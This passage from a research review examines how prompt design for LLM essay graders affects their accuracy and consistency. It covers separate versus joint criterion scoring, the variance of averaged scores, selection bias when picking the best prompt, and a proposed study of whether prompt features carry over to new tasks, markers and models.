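The rewritten rubric did about as well as the original on most of the essay tests. This result does not show how justifying a score first affects grading, because the rubric's output format put the score before the required justifications for each quality. Two of the rubric's rules also conflicted. An essay with acceptable content but the lowest level for both language and grammar met the conditions for a 2, but another rule gave a 1 to any essay at the lowest level on any quality.

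The optimised prompt had a higher error than the single rubric in 19 of 20 comparisons. Dev and colleagues think the optimiser may have overfitted, adapting the prompt to quirks of the practice examples that were absent from real work.

The way they made those examples supports this explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote an answer meant to earn a particular score, and the software kept it only if o4-mini, a reasoning model, gave it the same score. This filter would tend to remove borderline work, which is the hardest to grade. GPT-4.1 mini's error with small criteria trees was 8% to 10% on the practice essays but 14.2% on the real ones. The same problem may have affected the tree's weights. The printed essay tree gave 49% of the weight to structure and coherence and only 8% to language and mechanics, priorities that the official rubric doesn't contain.

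Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, however. The optimised essay prompt that RAND printed set a score range of 1 to 4, although the essays had scores from 1 to 6, so a grader that followed it could never give a 5 or a 6. Anyone who read the prompt could have caught the mistake. On TwistDNA, four models had exactly the same error with optimised prompts. They may all have given every attempt the same score, which would suggest a broken prompt more than subtle overfitting.

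### Why several scores can make a steadier total

The main argument for separate scores is that their average varies less from run to run. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a short online post, proposes having a model invent one or two dozen criteria, score each from 1 to 10, preferably in separate calls, and average the results.

Suppose there are $k$ criterion scores $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with variance $s^2$ over repeated runs, and that every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their average adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

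$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar c) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1) r s^2}{k^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}$$

With ten criteria and a standard deviation of 10 marks for each, the average has a standard deviation of 3.2 marks if $r = 0$ and 7.4 if $r = 0.5$. In the second case, adding more criteria would hardly help, because the standard deviation cannot fall below $s\sqrt{r}$, or 7.1 marks.

The value of $r$ depends partly on whether the model scores the criteria in one call or in separate calls. If it scores all ten in one response, each score becomes part of the input for the next, so a harsh first score may lower the rest. In separate calls, the model samples each score independently, so the random variation in one score should be almost uncorrelated with the variation in another.

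But ten separate calls take about as many requests as running the single rubric ten times. If the overall score also has a standard deviation of 10 marks, averaging ten independent runs reduces it to the same 3.2, so the steadier total comes from the number of calls rather than the bullet points.

Grading on very specific items can be highly repeatable even without averaging. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 rubric items five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.

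### How a steady total can be wrong

Suppose someone grades history essays on ten criteria, all of them about style. The total may barely change between runs, but it will be a poor measure of whether an essay answers the question. *Making LLM Graders Consistent* argues that somewhat arbitrary criteria can still give consistent totals, but acknowledges that the choice of criteria affects accuracy.

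Good criteria don't fully solve the problem, because the same mistake can affect several scores. A grader that overvalues fluent prose may give a fluent but empty essay too many marks for argument, evidence and structure. The formula also applies to such errors if $s$ and $r$ describe how they vary across essays instead of across runs. In that case, $r$ could be high even with separate calls, because the same model makes every judgment. Averaging would then remove little of the error, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal it.

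That correlation is difficult to estimate from the scores alone. Sunkavalli found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between models' scores for different qualities of the same essays. However, much of this is because good writers tend to do well on several qualities at once, so these figures don't estimate $r$ for the errors.

A better check is to compare the grader's verdict on each item with a human's. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends counting how often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails each item. If the grader keeps passing essays on "answers an objection" when they only mention an objection, the designer knows to rewrite that bullet.

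### Separate calls and itemised answers

Separate calls may help partly because they keep one judgment from influencing the next. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score qualities of school essays such as organisation and word choice. In 17 of 26 comparisons across the two models, the scores agreed significantly better with people's when each quality was scored in its own call. In four, they agreed significantly better when the qualities were scored together. Llama accounted for 11 of the 17 results favouring separate calls, and GPT-4o for all four favouring a single call.

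Separate calls helped much more when the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human answers was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 when it answered all the questions together. The correlation was lower because answering them together made it lean heavily towards "yes". Even so, separate scoring did not consistently beat a single overall score. GPT-4o's overall scores correlated at 0.536 with human overall scores, though this isn't directly comparable with the 0.464 because the human judgments were different.

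With newer models that reason before answering, the choice seems to matter less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make 5,003 judgments, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. On seven datasets with graded scales, average agreement with human labels changed by no more than 0.03 in weighted kappa. (That average also includes a specialised classifier whose verdicts stayed the same.)

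Individual verdicts changed more. On a smaller sample, Luna gave the same verdict in both designs 77% of the time, compared with 86% when it judged the whole rubric twice. Both designs required a verdict on every criterion, so the study doesn't show whether either would work better than a single overall score.

Bullet points without separate scores may make little difference. When Han and Kim presented rubrics as lists of subcriteria, agreement among their five models fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations.

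Yes-or-no items often appear more reliable than items that allow partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models' agreement with people was 0.72 to 0.76 (macro F1) with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this gap arises because chance agreement is higher with fewer options, so it doesn't prove that partial credit makes the grading worse.

Separate scores can still work well. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement among the raters on 91 of 103 criteria. Software calculated the total from the criterion scores, and with the best models, agreement on the total did not fall on any of the eight tasks. The models never gave a total directly, so the study can't show whether splitting the score helped.

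### Collecting evidence before giving one score

A grader can examine each criterion separately and still give a single overall score. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses one model call to find evidence for each part of the rubric and another to give the score.

In their example, a student says which plastic stretched most in an experiment and suggests how to improve the method. The rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion with two improvements, and 2 for a valid conclusion with one. The first call records whether there is a valid conclusion, which improvements the student suggests and how many. The second call gets this record, the original answer and the full rubric, and gives the score.

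With RAND's tree, the software must combine several scores into a total using fixed weights. In AutoSCORE, the model applies the rubric's own rules to the evidence and can check the original answer if the record looks wrong. The averaging formula doesn't apply to AutoSCORE's final step because that step isn't a sum.

The team tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 short answers and essays and compared it with a baseline in which the same model scored directly from the official rubric. The table shows each method's weighted kappa against human scores, with the baseline first.

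| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology answers | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| English answers | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

Kappa rose in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for English answers and essays. The biology rubric mostly required counting key points, so an extra step was less useful and could introduce mistakes. On the essays, GPT-4o's exact agreement with people fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, and its average error was still about one point on a six-point scale. Llama 3.1 70B improved much more, with exact agreement rising from 34.0% to 48.8%.

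The evidence records were useful but not always right. Two people checked a sample of science answers and found that the model correctly judged whether an answer had a valid conclusion 89.9% of the time, but counted the improvements to the experiment's design exactly right only 71.7% of the time. In the plastics example, the student suggested stating both the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp, but the record listed only the weight, and the answer received 2 points. If the suggestion about the type of plastic was also valid, the student lost a point because the record omitted it.

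The AutoSCORE team wrote the evidence record's format by hand for each task and did not test reasoning models. The baseline recorded no evidence, so the gains may come from writing down evidence rather than from using two calls. With Xiong and colleagues' evidence-centred prompts, the model collected evidence and gave a score in one response. A fair test of the second call would compare AutoSCORE with a prompt like that, using the same rubric and evidence fields.

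## Tests of whether a prompt design works beyond its original task

No experiment has yet varied justification, score ranges and bullet points separately and then tested the result on new subjects with new markers. A university needs both steps to know whether the sample history prompt would also work for economics essays or with next year's model. The study proposed here would do both.

### Ten prompts

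The study starts with eight prompts, one for each combination of three choices:

- The grader writes a justification of about 100 words before the score, or writes only the score.
- The prompt gives five bands with level descriptions, or only a scale of 0 to 100.
- The criteria appear as bullet points, or as a paragraph with the same wording.

All eight prompts ask for one overall mark, and each model grades every essay with every prompt. Let $e_{jbc}$ be the mean absolute error of a prompt, where $j$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if it has a justification, bands and bullets, and 0 if it doesn't. The average gain from a justification is

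$$\text{gain}_J = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,c}\left(e_{0bc} - e_{1bc}\right)$$

This average uses grades from all eight prompts, which can also be used to calculate the average gains from bands and bullets. The study can compare the gain from a justification with and without bands. If the gain disappears when the prompt has bands, justifications and bands are probably redundant, as written feedback and specific criteria seemed to be for GPT-4o on BIGGEN-Bench.

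*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, used a smaller design of this kind. It tested four grading prompts, with and without a reference answer and with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. But the prompts with reasoning also included worked examples, so the design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples.

Two more prompts, both with score bands and bullets, would help explain why a justification makes grading more reliable, if it does. One asks for the score before the justification, and the other replaces the justification with about 100 words of unrelated text.

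| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Score-first and direct scoring | The instruction to justify |
| Justification-first and score-first | Having the reasons in place before the score |
| Justification-first and unrelated text | The content of the reasons, apart from the extra text |

The unrelated text is there because a model does more computation when it processes more text before the score. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that meaningless filler improved accuracy across several tasks and models, and that longer filler helped more, up to a point. An earlier test on commercial models found no benefit, so the effect may not appear in every grader.

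The software should supply the unrelated text so that the model doesn't have to invent it. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that prompts asking for longer reasoning also change what the model writes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. The software could insert a neutral passage, cut to the length of the justification the model wrote for the same essay. If a model's interface doesn't allow this, the prompt could ask the model to copy the passage.

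If a model has built-in reasoning, the test should run with it both on and off where possible, because the model can produce reasons before the score even when the prompt asks for the score first.

### What to freeze and what to change

Researchers can adjust the prompts' wording using a development set of essays that people have already marked. They freeze the prompts, the model settings, the software that extracts the scores and the comparisons they plan to report. They then test the prompts on material that nobody used to develop them.

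| What is new | What a successful test rules out |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same question | The prompt only suited the development essays |
| Questions, subjects and rubrics | The prompt only suited the original task |
| Models | The prompt relied on a habit of one model |
| Human markers | The prompt only matched the severity or preferences of the original markers |

Testing a prompt with new markers matters because a prompt tuned to a single pair's scores could reflect that pair's habits, and some markers agree much more closely than others. In Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam, ten fixed pairs of people marked the scripts, and the average difference between the two markers was 0.85 points out of 35 in one pair and 3.55 in another.

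If the new tasks also have new markers, a drop in agreement could come from the tasks or the markers. Each group of markers should therefore also mark some of the essays assigned to the other group.

The model should grade every essay at least three times with each prompt, writing a new justification each time. This measures repeatability and shows whether scores differ more between two prompts than between two runs of the same prompt.

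The study also needs several wordings of each prompt, because a result could depend on one phrase. Kishore (2026) suggests in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* using six to ten wordings that differ only in details such as the order of the level descriptions, the role given to the model and the output format. Two experts should check that the wordings are equivalent. A version that adds a criterion doesn't count as a rewording, because it changes what the grader measures.

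By that definition, turning a paragraph into bullet points is close to a rewording. If bullets change the error no more than an ordinary rewording does, there is no reason to recommend them. With ten designs, six wordings and three runs, each model would grade an essay 180 times, so it may make sense to test the rewordings on only some of the essays.

Every result should appear next to that of a baseline that always predicts the average. This baseline gives every essay $\bar h_{\text{dev}}$, the average human mark in the development set. The grader's improvement over it is

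$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g_i - h_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar h_{\text{dev}} - h_i)^2}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect marks, 0 means the grader did no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. The baseline average should come from the development set because a university wouldn't know the average human mark for new essays in advance. Corsi and colleagues used the average of the test essays, which is harder to beat and would also be useful to report. Grading blank sheets and official answers, as Lin did, is an easy extra check.

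A model's scores can agree well with human scores and still be biased. Kishore generated artificial scores for 120 short pieces of writing, making the model scores rise with length more than the human scores did. The combined model scores still met every conventional standard for agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between the model and human scores with the length of each piece. The proposed study should make the same comparison for length and for any other feature that shouldn't earn marks.

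### Why the best of 27 prompts looks better than it is

Suppose 27 prompts, as many as Corsi and colleagues tried with each model, are equally good. Each has a true error of 7 marks, but each estimate of that error has an independent standard error of 0.6 marks. Some prompts will look better than others by luck, and the researchers will choose the one with the lowest estimated error.

If $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of $K$ equally good prompts will appear better than average by

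$$\text{expected lead} = \sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\big]$$

For 27 prompts, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.0, so the expected lead is $0.6 \times 2.0 = 1.2$ marks. The winning prompt would seem to have an error of about 5.8 marks, but its expected error on new essays would still be 7. Testing only four prompts lowers $\kappa_K$ to 1.03, but the best would still look about 0.6 marks better than average.

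The lead is smaller when all the prompts grade the same essays. If the sample happens to include many essays that are hard to mark, the estimated error of every prompt goes up, which doesn't help any one of them win. Only luck that affects some prompts more than others can do that. If the estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the expected lead becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K$$

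With a correlation of 0.8, the lead shrinks from 1.2 marks to 0.54, and with 0.95 it shrinks to 0.27. But the luck that the prompts share still affects the winner's measured error, so an unusually easy set of essays will make that error too low even if the right prompt won.

In practice, some of the lead will be real because the prompts won't be equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If the prompts' true errors have a standard deviation of $s$, and the luck specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\eta$, the real share is

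$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $\sigma_\eta$ is 0.27. If $s$ were 0.3, a little over half of the winner's lead would remain on new essays.

Hu and Tang also measured the problem by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving maths problems, keeping any version that scored better on a small selection set. With 16 items in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These weren't grading tasks, and the models made many rounds of choices, so the figures don't predict how large the problem would be in a single comparison of prompts for grading essays.

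To correct this, they scored the original and final instructions on 64 items they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so the separate set also needs to be large.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole procedure for selecting prompts, not just the prompt it selects. They fix a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a new pool of items in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the result. The average score over many splits estimates how well the shortlist and selection rule will do on new work.

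The proposed study depends less on this kind of luck than a contest between ten prompts would, because its main results are a few average effects that the researchers choose in advance. But if they then recommend the prompt with the lowest error, they need new essays to estimate its true error.

### How often a gain carries over to a new task

Fresh essays on the same question can't show whether the gain carries over to other tasks. Suppose a prompt reduces the error by 1.5 marks on average, but its true effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 2 marks. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the share of new tasks that benefit is

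$$P(\text{gain} > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.5}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.75) \approx 0.77$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So about 77% of new tasks would benefit, and the prompt would make grading worse on the other 23%. The effects on 95% of tasks would lie between a loss of 2.4 marks and a gain of 5.4.

A statistical model can separate the average gain from its variation. Let $d_{itm}$ be how much the new prompt reduces the error on essay $i$ in task $t$ when model $m$ grades it, averaged over runs:

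$$d_{itm} = \delta + u_t + v_m + w_{tm} + \varepsilon_{itm}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average gain across tasks and models. The prompt-by-task term, $u_t$, is the extra gain or loss on task $t$, and the prompt-by-model term, $v_m$, is the same for model $m$. The term $w_{tm}$ covers effects specific to one combination of task and model, and $\varepsilon_{itm}$ covers the remaining variation between essays and runs. Anything that makes an essay equally hard to grade under both prompts cancels out. In the example, $\delta$ is 1.5 and $u_t$ has a standard deviation of 2.

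With $T$ tasks, $M$ models and $n$ essays per task, and with all the terms independent, the variance of the estimated average gain is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{TM} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{TMn}$$

Adding essays to the existing tasks reduces only the last term. Adding tasks reduces every term except the second, which shrinks only when the study includes more models.

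For a university that will use only one model, the next table shows that the standard deviation of the gain is 2 marks between tasks and 6 marks between essays on the same task.

| Tasks | Essays per task | Total essays | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 0.51 |

Spreading the original 600 essays over 20 tasks instead of two cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds, while marking ten times as many essays on the same two tasks barely reduces it. But someone who only cares about one exam should add essays from that exam, because variation between other tasks doesn't matter to them.

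The same arithmetic applies to any source of variation that a study samples only once. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between MT-Bench questions were the largest source of variation in a single score. Averaging over many questions reduces that variation but not a grader's tendency to score high or low. At the study's default settings, differences between graders in this tendency accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark's overall score.

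Extra runs of the same prompt and model usually improve reliability less than extra wordings or models do. In Kishore's artificial data, repeated runs agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. A coefficient that also counted differences between wordings and models as error was 0.74 for a single score. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four scores, from two wordings and two models, raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the amounts of variation for illustration, so real graders could give different figures.

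A study with few tasks also gives only a rough estimate of how widely the effect varies between tasks. If five tasks gave a standard deviation of 2 marks, its 95% interval would run from 1.2 to 5.7 marks, even if the researchers measured each task's effect perfectly. With an average gain of 1.5 marks, the share of new tasks that benefit could be anywhere from 60% to 89%. With 20 tasks, the range would be 70% to 84%.

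Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, estimated terms like these from real ratings. Sixteen models, given several types of prompt, rated transcripts of primary school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much the students in each class learned, and divided the variation in squared error among its sources.

The type of prompt alone accounted for about 2% of the variation, its interaction with the model for another 2%, and its interaction with the aspect of teaching for 1%. The combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%, so changing the prompt seems to have helped some models on some transcripts and hurt others, with little consistent benefit. Chain-of-thought prompts gave no measurable improvement. These figures are a poor estimate of what would happen in essay marking, because learning gains are a much noisier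 standard than essay marks and the 95% interval for the share due to prompt type alone ran from 0% to 58%.

### Tests that changed the grader or the work

Four recent studies tested graders under new conditions, but each kept its main grading prompt the same, so they can't show whether a prompt design would still help under those conditions.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined the effect of changing the grader, testing four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Moving from the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, from 46.3% to 61.7%, and gave a clear gain on a set of real chatbot conversations. No other step to the next size or release gave a reliable improvement. With two other models added for reference, a different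 model came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers.

The study also shows why repeated grading is a poor substitute for testing under new conditions. On LLMBar, the Qwen3 models made nearly the same errors on every run, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. A majority vote over five runs raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

New questions were less of a problem in Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. A Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on 480 essays about two questions scored 12,100 TOEFL essays about eight others. Its weighted kappa ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730, and the question had no significant effect on how often it chose the right proficiency level.

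This is good evidence that a trained grader can handle new topics. But all the essays were short argumentative pieces written for the same English test, so history coursework would be a much bigger change than a new topic. The model returned only a score and used one rubric prompt throughout, so the study can't show whether the rubric or the extra training made the results stable.

Although the average was steady, the model also scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than essays by speakers of East Asian languages that people had put at the same level. This may be bias, or the three human levels may have been too broad to show real differences in quality. Either way, a test of transfer should compare errors between groups of students as well as between tasks.

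In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the basic prompt the same but changed the labels and the students' answers. Qwen 2.5 72B graded short science answers using a rubric and a reference answer, with 76% accuracy when there were two possible labels and 57% when there were five. Chance agreement is lower with more labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. A prompt that works for pass-or-fail marking may therefore do much worse when used to award partial credit.

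Replacing words in the students' answers with synonyms reduced agreement more than adding typing errors or paraphrasing did. Some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark was sometimes fair. These changes test whether the grader can handle differently worded answers, not whether a result holds when the prompt is reworded.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined whether criteria such as grammar and vocabulary separately control the scores given by 25 small base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. For each criterion, they had another model make good exam answers worse on that criterion alone, then measured how the base models' internal activity differed between the original and altered versions.

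They then added these difference patterns back while the models graded the damaged answers. If the grammar pattern were specific to grammar, adding it to an answer with damaged grammar should have raised the score more than adding the vocabulary pattern. Most patterns raised the score, but the one matching the damage raised it by an average of only 0.0074 points more than the others, or 1.74% of its own effect.

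A base model may score several criteria separately while relying mostly on one general impression of quality. But every model used the same grading prompt, so we can't tell from this result whether bullet points would help them separate the criteria better. The graders people normally use have had much more training, and their scores for different criteria may be more independent.

### Tests that changed the prompt

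Habibullah and colleagues tested the same prompt change, a strict preamble, across models and tasks. It didn't help any of the 17 open models on the computer vision exam, but it reduced the error of seven of them on the machine learning exam.

The likely reason is that 15 of the 17 models had marked the machine learning exam too generously under the neutral prompt, so harsher marking cancelled some of the inflation. The more generous a model had been, the more the preamble tended to help (the correlation between its original bias and the change in error was −0.73). The preamble's effect depended heavily on the exam, which a test on either exam alone would have missed. A model's error on one exam also barely predicted its error on the other (rank correlation −0.07), so the choice of model didn't carry over either.

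They also tested the preamble's two main instructions, separately and together, on three models to find out which part made the grading worse. "Never give partial credit" alone made two of the models give nearly everyone zero. The third model did worse with the instruction to award the minimum defensible score. In a separate test on five models, changing only the adjective in "You are a HARSH teaching assistant" shifted the error by about one to two points, far less than the instructions did.

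Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* that instructions for writing rubrics carry over only partly to other questions. In their system, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a rubric for a short-answer question and graded answers with it, giving a brief justification before each score. GPT-5.4 then analyzed the errors and revised the general instructions for writing rubrics. The team did this separately for ten questions and tested each set of instructions on the other nine.

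The revised instructions improved grading on a new question in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on how detailed the starting instructions were. They matched or beat instructions tuned for that question in only 3% to 27% of cases. The highest figure came from a detailed five-step starting procedure, and the lowest from a single starting sentence. A detailed starting procedure may leave less room to adapt to the quirks of one question.

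In this study, the model agreed less with human scores on four of the ten questions when it had the official expert rubric than when it had none. The rubrics were written for people and used phrases such as "thoughtful and thorough", which may have been too vague for a small model to apply.

Evidence on moving a tuned prompt to a new model comes mainly from tasks other than grading. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks and then used them with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Most of the tuned prompts still beat the originals, though generally by a smaller margin than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse.
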